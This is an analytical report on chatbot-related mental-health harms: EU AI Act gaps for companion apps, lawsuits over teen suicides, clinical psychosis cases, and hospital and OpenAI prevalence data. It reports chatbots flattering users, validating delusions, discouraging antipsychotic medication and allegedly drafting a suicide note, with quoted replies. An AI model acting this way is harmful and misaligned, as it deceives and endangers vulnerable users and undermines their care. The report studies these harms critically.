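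The European Commission's draft guidelines put more responsibility on the provider. If a company presents a system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service will not be enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Read literally, this could make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk, but only because someone might use it to screen applicants or mark exams. Comforting a suicidal user would still not be a listed high-risk use. But if the chatbot were high-risk for another reason, its provider would have to look for foreseeable risks to health, and might then examine the risks to suicidal users too.

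Products sold for "wellbeing" fall into another gap. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or alleviate disease, among other medical purposes. The European Commission considers that a chatbot marketed for specific mental health conditions, or as a guide through therapeutic interventions, would probably qualify. If the device rules also require an outside body to assess the chatbot, the AI Act classifies it as high-risk. A company can avoid both classifications by promising to help people "feel calmer" and never mentioning depression, even though the conversations might be identical.

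This boundary also gives companies a reason not to look for evidence. A company can keep selling its app as a source of support without testing whether it relieves depression, but running a clinical trial to find out would go some way towards declaring a medical purpose.

### A companion app under the Act

Suppose a company advertises an app as "a partner who is always there". The app's character remembers what users tell it, messages them if they stay away for a day, and sounds hurt when they say goodbye. One user, a lonely 19-year-old, stops seeing friends, talks to the character until four every morning, and eventually attempts suicide.

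Article 5(1)(a) bans purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The chatbots' wounded goodbyes are the best candidate for this ban. If designers wrote them to keep people talking, a regulator can fairly call them purposeful. The case is less clear if the model learned them in training because users rewarded them, as may have happened with GPT-4o's flattery. The company would then argue that nobody intended them.

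The regulator would also have to connect the technique to the harm. In its discussion of AI-assisted scams under the same ban, the European Commission requires a plausible causal link between the system and the victim's loss. Tracing a suicide attempt to one feature of an app is much harder than tracing a bank transfer to a fake phone call.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, the vulnerability must come from age, disability, or social or economic situation. The system must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Commission reads "vulnerabilities" broadly, including emotional ones. A 14-year-old would have a strong claim to protection based on age, and a psychiatric illness may count as a disability. Ordinary loneliness is a weaker basis, even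 though lonely people are the app's most likely users.

Nothing on the Act's high-risk list, Annex III, fits a social companion chatbot whose users only type. The European Commission's draft guidelines state that the Act does not specifically classify language-based social companions as high-risk. The exception is an app meant to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face on a video call. Typed words are not biometric data, so an app that infers despair from the sentence "I can't go on" would not be high-risk, though one that infers it from a trembling voice could be.

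In one of the Commission's own examples, a smartwatch that uses voice and heart rate to tell its wearer that she seems sad, and suggests how to feel better, is a high-risk system. An app that talks to her about that sadness every night is not high-risk if it works from text. The distinction has some basis, since emotion recognition rests on doubtful science and people may not know it is happening, but these reasons have little to do with which product is more likely to harm her. The company in this example could also remove its mood detector, keep the voice calls and the hurt replies when users say goodbye, and return to the transparency tier.

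Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to the high-risk list without a new law, but only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

The requirement to fit an existing area is probably the harder one for a companion app to meet. The closest area is "access to and enjoyment of essential private services", but the uses now listed under it concern who gets a benefit, a loan, insurance or an ambulance. A lawyer might argue that an app used in place of a therapist affects the enjoyment of healthcare, but that argument would be hard to make for a virtual girlfriend. Adding a new area would require legislation, and the Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

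The comparison of risks may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the listed uses vary so much. They include safety systems at waterworks and software that catches students cheating, and Article 7 does not settle which listed use should be the benchmark. If it is the software for catching cheating, a companion app need not be as dangerous as a faulty safety system at a waterworks.

Even the remaining duty, transparency under Article 50, may require nothing. A provider need not tell users they are dealing with AI if that would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, and many companion apps have "AI" in their names. Where the duty does apply, the provider must give the notice by the first interaction at the latest, and Article 50 does not require the provider to repeat it.

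The notice would have done little for the 19-year-old, because someone can know that a companion is software and still stay up with it until four in the morning. In Østergaard's original hypothesis about delusions, knowing that the partner is a machine is part of the problem. The notice may help people who are confused about what they are talking to, but it does not address dependence or flattery.

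Under the Act's risk tiers, this company has to give at most one short notice, unless a regulator can prove a breach of Article 5. Consumer, data protection and online platform laws may add other duties.

### The Commission's review of May 2026

The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of bans and high-risk uses. The first review missed its August 2025 deadline (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). It came out on May 20, 2026.

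The European Commission gathered evidence by consulting national governments, holding a public consultation and analysing databases of AI incidents. Seven governments wrote that they saw no need to amend the high-risk list, and many said the same in meetings. They generally thought it was too early for changes because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the guidelines did not yet exist. One unnamed Member State asked whether self-help therapy chatbots not covered by the medical-device rules should count as high-risk.

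The public consultation ran from June 6 to July 18, 2025, and drew 547 responses. About a fifth of respondents suggested adding uses or areas to the high-risk list. The Commission describes companion and mental-support chatbots as a recurring issue but does not say how many respondents raised it. It counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the current list, so the roughly 80 percent who proposed no additions are weak evidence that the list is adequate.

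The incident analysis is the weakest part of the review for chatbots. Staff took 3,791 incidents from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The monitor collects reports automatically, mostly from the media. The incidents dated from January 1, 2024, to May 31, 2025, so even the most recent were almost a year old when the review was published, and the analysis missed most of the lawsuits over chatbots.

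Staff then sorted the incidents by the part of the Act that might cover them. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 10 percent involved regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Others concerned unlabelled deepfakes or risks that had not yet harmed anyone. About 30 percent, or roughly 1,100 incidents, received closer study. Two-thirds of those were relevant to the bans, and the rest fell within one of the eight high-risk areas.

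This procedure could show that an existing area needed another entry, but it was badly suited to finding a harm outside every area. A suicide after months of using a companion app could have entered the closer study only as a possible case of banned manipulation. In its account of the incidents, the Commission flags sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation but mentions no chatbot case, although an American mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide had been in the news since October 2024. But the Commission warns that the databases are incomplete and unverified, and that many entries are too brief to classify.

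The Commission chose to keep monitoring therapy and companion chatbots. It reasoned that those that qualify as medical devices already face strict rules, that the most harmful of the others may fall under Article 5, and that any with emotion recognition may be high-risk. It also pointed to further safeguards in data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It suggested that telling users they are talking to AI might soften the psychological impact, but cited no evidence for this.

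It added that most self-help chatbots do not fit any use now on the list. This is a circular argument for leaving the list unchanged, because the question was whether to add a use.

The Commission's caution about evidence is more persuasive. It reads Article 7 as requiring a demonstrable risk comparable to those already listed, so novelty and public concern are not enough to justify a new entry. A mostly automated collection of news stories could not demonstrate such a risk. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, makes the opposite complaint, that therapy chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and still escape classification. But documenting that a death followed chatbot use does not show that the chatbot caused it, and the Commission was right to want stronger evidence.

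The Act's reporting rules are poorly suited to producing evidence about chatbots in the transparency tier, where it is most needed. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, but providers of companion apps in the transparency tier have no such duty. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents under a separate chapter of the Act, which may bring in some cases involving ChatGPT or Gemini. That rule would not cover a small companion service running on a less powerful model.

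### Guidelines and postponed dates

The day before the review came out, the Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification. Governments had cited the lack of guidelines as a reason to wait, but the draft mostly confirmed the existing position on companions. The draft was open for comment until July 23, 2026, and the compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

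The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk duties for uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The duties for regulated products, including medical devices, now start on August 2, 2028. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, except for some that public authorities use. If the Commission listed companion apps now, their providers would have a year, and possibly longer, before any high-risk duty applied.

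The same package shows how quickly the EU can act when it accepts there is a gap. The Commission had concluded in its review that the Act's bans did not cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added both to Article 5, and the new bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

The new bans cover more than systems that providers intend to produce the forbidden images. A provider also breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its product and the product lacks adequate safeguards. Basing the high-risk list on intended purpose was therefore a choice, and lawmakers can choose differently. The comparison with chatbots has limits, though, because a regulator can find out whether an app produces a forbidden image by trying it, while showing that an app makes people dependent takes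 much longer.

The amendments also gave the AI Office, a department of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These should include ChatGPT and Gemini. A national authority will usually supervise a companion app built on another company's model.

### American laws and companies' own rules

The United States has a similar boundary around medical devices. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration also leaves alone low-risk "general wellness" products, and has included help with relaxation, stress and self-esteem among its examples. But the agency has long regulated some software that treats psychiatric conditions.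 As in Europe, a chatbot's maker can largely decide whether the chatbot counts as a medical device by choosing what to claim about it.

Colorado's AI law of May 2024, as originally passed, came closest to the European model. Its main duties applied to systems that make, or play a substantial part in, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, healthcare or legal services. It expressly excluded chatbots that give information and answer questions, if they had a policy against discriminatory or harmful content and played no substantial part in such decisions. Companies still had to tell consumers that they were dealing with AI unless this was obvious, which is almost exactly the rule in Article 50. The law was mainly aimed at discrimination, so a companion app that harmed its users without discriminating between them would have raised no problem under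 its main provisions.

Leading AI developers, who knew the most about their products, did not rank these harms highly either. They publish frameworks that name the dangers they consider serious enough to delay or block a model's release. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. Persuasion was closest to the harms at issue here, but the concern was mainly that someone might use a model to change other people's beliefs. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework on April 15, 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, and said it would handle the risk through other policies.

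Anthropic's framework concentrated on weapons and on models that could do AI research on their own. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, again focusing on deliberate misuse. These frameworks deal with catastrophes, so leaving out loneliness or delusions is not in itself negligent, and companies did test for some mental health risks elsewhere. But OpenAI did not announce until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

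## Individual cases: clinical reports and families' accounts

Most of the deaths that made chatbots a political issue became known through newspapers and lawsuits. The public has usually seen only parts of the conversations, and the family, its lawyers or the dead person chose which parts. Doctors have since published a few cases of psychosis, with the medical histories that lawsuits often leave out.

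### Deaths reported by families and in lawsuits

In March 2023, a Belgian widow told her husband's story in La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*. Pierre, as the newspaper called him, was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. Over about two years he had put his doctorate aside, become obsessed with climate change, withdrawn from his family and turned to religion. About a year before he died, his wife pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. He began talking to Eliza, a chatbot from an American start-up, only in the last six weeks of his life.

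Pierre had saved the conversations, and La Libre's journalists read them. They found that Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning, never contradicted him, and told him he loved it more than his wife. When he confided suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. The start-up's founder replied that the team was working on safety, and the chatbot began directing users who expressed such thoughts to prevention services.

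His widow is convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist who had treated him agrees. Both knew him, which gives their opinion some weight, but neither could observe what would have happened without the chatbot. His earlier decline makes it unlikely that the chatbot caused his distress, but it may well have worsened it.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) describes the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who used the companion chatbot Character.AI. The judge took the account from the complaint by Setzer's mother and, as the law requires at that stage, assumed it was true, so it is not a finding of fact, although it reads like one.

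According to the complaint, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters, which he felt he had fallen in love with. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with the character, and killed himself.

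In this account, heavy use came before the diagnoses, which supports his mother's claim that the app harmed him. But his symptoms may have begun before he was diagnosed, and the timeline comes from only one side of the case. In the arguments the judge considered, Character.AI's maker offered no competing account and mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law.

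OpenAI, by contrast, has disputed the facts in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued in August 2025. According to their complaint, as summarized by Fortune (2025), Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, then confided in it about his mental health, and later told it he was thinking about suicide. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods and often failed to offer crisis resources. They count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content.

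OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the chats showed it had not caused his death. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and the court was to decide what would become public.

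Both sides' numbers could be correct, because a count of mentions includes encouragement, sympathy and hotline referrals, while a count of referrals leaves out everything else ChatGPT wrote. If Adam had been suicidal for years, ChatGPT did not cause his first suicidal thoughts, but it could still have worsened them, or a better-designed chatbot might have connected him with an adult. If OpenAI's count is right, repeating a referral more than a hundred times did not keep him safe.

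The killing of Suzanne Adams, 83, extended the issue to people other than users. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. Part of the evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions does not depend on the wrongful death lawsuit, because Soelberg had posted several hours of videos of his ChatGPT conversations on YouTube. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that in these videos ChatGPT denies that he is mentally ill, backs his suspicion of a conspiracy, and says he has been chosen for a divine mission. ChatGPT also affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him.

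The public conversations between Stein-Erik Soelberg and ChatGPT contain no discussion of killing his mother, Suzanne Adams, or himself. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested he see a mental health professional and that OpenAI refused to hand over the full chat history. Nobody can verify the first claim from the public conversations, because they come from videos that Soelberg selected. OpenAI's first statement called the case heartbreaking and described improvements to ChatGPT, but did not address the merits of the allegations.

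Augustin (2025), in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, mentions Soelberg's history of harmful alcohol use and a previous suicide attempt, and the estate's lawyers describe him as already unstable when he encountered GPT-4o. They claim that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and helped direct them at his mother. She had never used ChatGPT, so the argument that anyone who dislikes a chatbot can close the app does not apply to her.

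Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide in early October 2025, and his family sued Google the following March over his conversations with Gemini. They say that Gemini drafted a suicide note for him (Fortune, 2026). Their complaint also alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered" (quoted in a separate Fortune article, 2026). Google replied that Gemini had "clarified that it was AI" and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

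These statements are compatible if Gemini gave a hotline number in its replies but no separate system detected the danger or interrupted the conversation. Only the full record can show whether that happened. Google's defence also bears on the EU's transparency duty, which mainly requires that chatbots tell people they are dealing with AI. If Google is right, Gavalas was told this, and it did not prevent his death.

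The most recent lawsuits make the boldest claims. In October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, 15, sued OpenAI. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law say that he was a healthy boy, top of his class, and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations over three months until he believed that life was suffering. They also say police found no family or emotional cause for his death. In November, a suit reached federal court in which a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, led their "once-healthy" 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

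Such accounts, if courts accept them, would show a chatbot causing harm in someone who was well, which the Belgian, Raine and Soelberg cases do not. So far they rest on the plaintiffs' word. The reported police finding would be stronger evidence than a family's impression, but a police inquiry can't replace a psychiatric history, and teenagers can hide distress from everyone around them.

### Three patients described by their doctors

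The medical cases are less dramatic but much better documented. The case of "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional in California, comes closest to showing a chatbot bringing on an illness. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but had never had psychosis or mania. She had worked with language models and understood how they function.

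After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o for various tasks, including finding out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night urging the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she could build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it reassured her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

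Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions resolved, and she went home after seven days.

Her relapse three months later is the most informative part of the case. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, gone back on the stimulant, lost sleep while travelling, and resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. In drug safety, a symptom that returns when a patient restarts a drug is evidence that the drug caused it. Here nearly every possible cause returned at once, so the relapse doesn't show which was responsible. ChatGPT had also moved to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues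 accept that this suggests the chatbot's role was coincidental, but they conclude from the chat logs that it helped her first delusions to form. Both readings can be right if she was prone to psychosis when short of sleep and GPT-4o encouraged delusions that she could have developed without it.

The second patient, a man in his thirties in England, had no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin (the active drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total, and he talked at length to GPT-4o, which he said was helping him process the psychedelic experience. When his partner and a friend brought him to hospital, he believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it. Shah and Morrin had the transcript of a long conversation that began after he took the drugs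 and continued in the emergency department (*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, 2026).

ChatGPT sensibly advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it was mostly effusive. It wrote that his brain wasn't fried but "finally unboxed", that he might be "a prototype for what's next", and that together they were "borderline cosmic". It also suggested branding for spreading his revelations.

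ChatGPT's most worrying replies came when he asked about his own condition. When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care", implying that his doubt was a sign he was well. When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that others could mistake a spiritual experience for a crisis. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic he had just been prescribed. He refused the drug and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

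Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. He then agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks but was still mildly manic when he entered a private clinic. He stopped the olanzapine there against advice but still recovered. He later described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. They also list his lack of sleep, his gambling debts, stress at work and the death of a parent.

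The patient gave the same prompt to another language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This is some evidence that the first chatbot's replies were avoidable, but it isn't a fair test, because the other model probably answered without the earlier hours of talk about enlightenment.

In the third case, the psychosis clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a history of social anxiety who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone, he had improved little. By then he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called "Noah" and described as "the only person that understands me". When he worried about the medication, the chatbot agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

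His doctors switched him to monthly injections so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a pill. They explained why chatbots tend to agree with people, but did not argue with him about whether Noah was right. They also helped him cut down his use and moved his main source of support to an in-person group. His delusions weakened over about three months, and he came to feel that Noah had misled him.

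He did better on injections, which suggests that missed doses had been at least part of the problem, but this doesn't show why he missed them. Many people with psychosis stop their medication because they don't believe they are ill, and the doctors acknowledge that this could have contributed. Their short report also quotes Noah without mentioning a transcript, so it is weaker evidence of what the chatbot wrote than the other two.

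### What a case can establish

Good case reports can settle some questions that surveys and experiments cannot. The transcripts prove, without a control group, that a widely used chatbot, in ordinary use, told a psychotic man in an emergency department that he was not ill. Case reports also establish the order of events, at least roughly. The English patient took the drugs before the conversation began, and Ms. A lost a night's sleep before she opened ChatGPT.

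Case reports can also show that a route to harm exists. The clearest such route is interference with treatment, rather than the gradual growth of a delusion. In the English case, there is separate evidence for the prescription, the chatbot's advice against the drug, the patient's refusal, and the reason he gave at the time. He might have refused anyway, as people in a manic state often do, but there were few steps and staff saw most of them happen.

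The causal link between flattery and delusion is less direct and harder to check. In an article from the University of California, San Francisco, UCSF (2026), Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who treated Ms. A, compared heavy chatbot use to a patient's habit of taking a lot of showers when becoming manic. Nobody thinks the showers cause the mania, and heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom. A transcript full of alarming replies does not rule this out, because a person who is becoming psychotic will write alarming messages, and a sycophantic model will reply with similar ones.

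The patients' recovery also doesn't show what made them ill, because all three cut back on chatbots while receiving medication, sleeping better, staying off drugs or seeing more of other people. Their doctors were right to change several things at once, since the aim was to make them better, but nobody can say how much cutting back on chatbots helped.

One case described by Abesadze and colleagues has stronger causal evidence. A 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history became paranoid and hallucinated after replacing table salt with a toxic bromide compound, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide poisoning is a recognized cause of psychosis, so doctors could explain his illness without knowing his personality or past. Months of validation from a chatbot leave no comparable physical trace, which makes their role in an illness harder to establish.

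Sarma and colleagues planned to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records, partly to look for warning signs of a crisis. The comparison would not show what would have happened without the chatbot, but it would provide evidence from a group of patients whose doctors had assessed them before anyone knew what the logs contained, rather than from a handful of memorable transcripts.

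### How cases come to light

The known cases are a highly selective sample. Newspapers report striking stories that someone is willing to tell. A lawsuit requires a serious injury, a plaintiff, and usually a saved conversation that looks bad for the company, so lawsuits leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide. Lawyers also look for more clients once the first cases attract attention. When a California court grouped the ChatGPT cases into one proceeding, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they intended to file more, according to OpenAI. A rise in lawsuits may therefore reflect more harm, more publicity, or both.

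The filter also hides cases. Pierre's family understood what he had been discussing only after his death, and Sewell Setzer's therapist never knew about the app. If the conversations had been deleted, the two deaths might never have been connected to a chatbot. The number of people harmed could therefore be higher or lower than the number of published cases, and dividing published cases by users would not give a meaningful rate.

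Patterns within the known cases are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o was the model in the Raine and Soelberg lawsuits, in the English case, and in Ms. A's first episode. Dangerous sycophancy could explain this pattern, but GPT-4o was also the default model in the most popular chatbot, so it would appear often even if all models were equally risky. Age raises the same difficulty. Abesadze and colleagues cite a review of 36 media cases in which severe outcomes were reported disproportionately among adolescents. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, or journalists may be more likely to report a child's death.

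Pierre and colleagues also question news reports of psychosis in people who were previously well. Without a careful clinical history, a reporter can easily miss an undiagnosed mood disorder, a relative with psychosis, cannabis or stimulant use, or a few nights without sleep. If her doctors had not recorded the rest of her history, Ms. A would have seemed a convincing example of a healthy young professional made psychotic by ChatGPT.

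The medical papers are not always independent of the news either. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* draws its cases largely from media accounts and court documents. Abesadze and colleagues refer to "35 clinical cases", but these are 35 sources, including opinion articles, a survey of students and a report on 38 patients. They label one entry a case-based clinical report. It describes a 56-year-old man with persecutory delusions, harmful alcohol use and a past suicide attempt. This is Soelberg, whose story Augustin had taken from the *Wall Street Journal*. A tally of newspaper stories, lawsuits and medical publications could therefore count him three times.

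## Hospital records and company usage data

Published cases can't show how common a harm is. Hospitals can count their patients and AI companies their users, so both can calculate what share had problems. The shares published so far are small and easy to misread.

### Psychiatric records in Tennessee and Denmark

In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They searched for AI-related keywords in clinicians' notes on people receiving mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to discard chance matches.

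This left 73 of the 215,712 patients. Seventeen had used AI in ways unrelated to their illness, such as asking ChatGPT for recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot. The remaining 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to make their psychosis worse. The researchers classed these last 28 cases, about one in every 7,700 patients, as AI psychosis.

Seventeen of these 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among the patients with neutral use (3 of 17) or with delusions about AI (8 of 28). The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and had brought on new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3. In 6 others AI had become the subject of the delusion, and 1 fitted no category. These judgements don't support the conclusion that chatbots are making healthy people psychotic.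 They are compatible with the number of first episodes, because symptoms have often been building for some time before a person first sees a doctor about them. Most of the 28 also had some psychiatric history, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit a difference in what clinicians hear from patients. A clinician who takes a new patient's full history and asks what has changed lately may be more likely to hear about a chatbot than one who has treated the same person for ten years. Youth is a weaker explanation, since the patients with neutral use were about as young (a median age of 29, against 27.5).

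Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Those months were about 57 percent of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. GPT-4o's sycophancy could account for the excess, but so could other changes: ChatGPT was gaining users quickly, and clinicians were starting to read about AI psychosis in the news and perhaps to ask about it. The release date is also a poor marker for sycophancy, because OpenAI's most flattering update came almost a year later and newer models had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default before the study ended. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but say their design cannot establish causation.

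Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist who raised the possibility of chatbot-induced delusions in 2023, had already run a similar search with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. They searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*. Two people read the notes, and the team concluded that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of the patients.

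Aarhus University's *New research* reports worsened delusions as the main problem, along with suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and possible worsening of mania. Other patients may have benefited from using chatbots, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 38 Danish patients are about 0.07 percent of those screened, five times the Vanderbilt share. Part of the difference is that the Danish team counted any apparent psychiatric harm, while the Vanderbilt team counted only worsened psychosis. The Danish patients may also have been sicker on average, since they came from a specialist psychiatric service.

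Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had heard about and written down. He is probably right that both hospitals missed many cases. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to staff paying more attention.

But record searches can also overcount harm. A reader looking for harm from chatbots may well attribute a patient's growing delusions to his confiding in ChatGPT, even if the illness was getting worse anyway. The Danish researchers accept that they have not shown causation. Neither team could compare its cases with similar patients who did not use chatbots, because clinicians don't routinely record who uses them.

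### OpenAI's weekly estimates

AI companies can examine the conversations directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates the shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The numbers of people in the last column are the shares multiplied by 800 million.

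| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

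The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides defining each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and then estimated how much of ChatGPT's real traffic matched them. It called these estimates an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might "change materially" as its methods improved.

Windows Central described OpenAI's figure of 560,000 as users turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI had counted people who showed possible signs of an emergency, whether or not they wanted help. The count might include someone in a manic state who asked for a business plan. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* stayed closer to OpenAI's wording, reporting 1.2 million people with indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

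### Why a good detector is often wrong

Rare conditions are hard to count, even with an accurate detector. Suppose that 0.15 percent of users are planning or intending suicide in a given week, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would catch 1,350 of the 1,500 true cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 998,500 users. About 57 percent of the people it flagged would be true cases.

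This detector wrongly flags only about one in a thousand ordinary users, yet more than four in ten of its flags are wrong because ordinary users far outnumber the users it is meant to find. If the true share of those users were 0.07 percent, as in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, only 39 percent of its flags would be correct.

The error can also change the headline number. In the example, 0.15 percent was the true share. If it were instead the share that the detector flagged, the true share would be about 0.06 percent, or roughly 445,000 people rather than 1.2 million. A detector could also undercount if it missed most true cases, for instance because it did not recognise the euphemisms people used for suicide.

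These error rates are invented. OpenAI published none with its estimates and did not say whether it had corrected for false flags. It did acknowledge that it has to tolerate some false flags to catch a useful share of real cases, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that the figures depend on OpenAI's internal classifiers and that nobody outside the company has verified them. Outsiders could do so by reading samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, though this would raise privacy problems.

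Multiplying 0.15 percent by the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in November 2026 gives an updated estimate of 1.8 million people, but this assumes that newer users resemble older ones and that people write the same things to newer models. OpenAI cautioned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with those of October 2025.

### Two percentages that should not be compared

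Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013 percent "converges with evidence provided by OpenAI", citing the company's estimates of 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages. All three are small, but they measure very different things.

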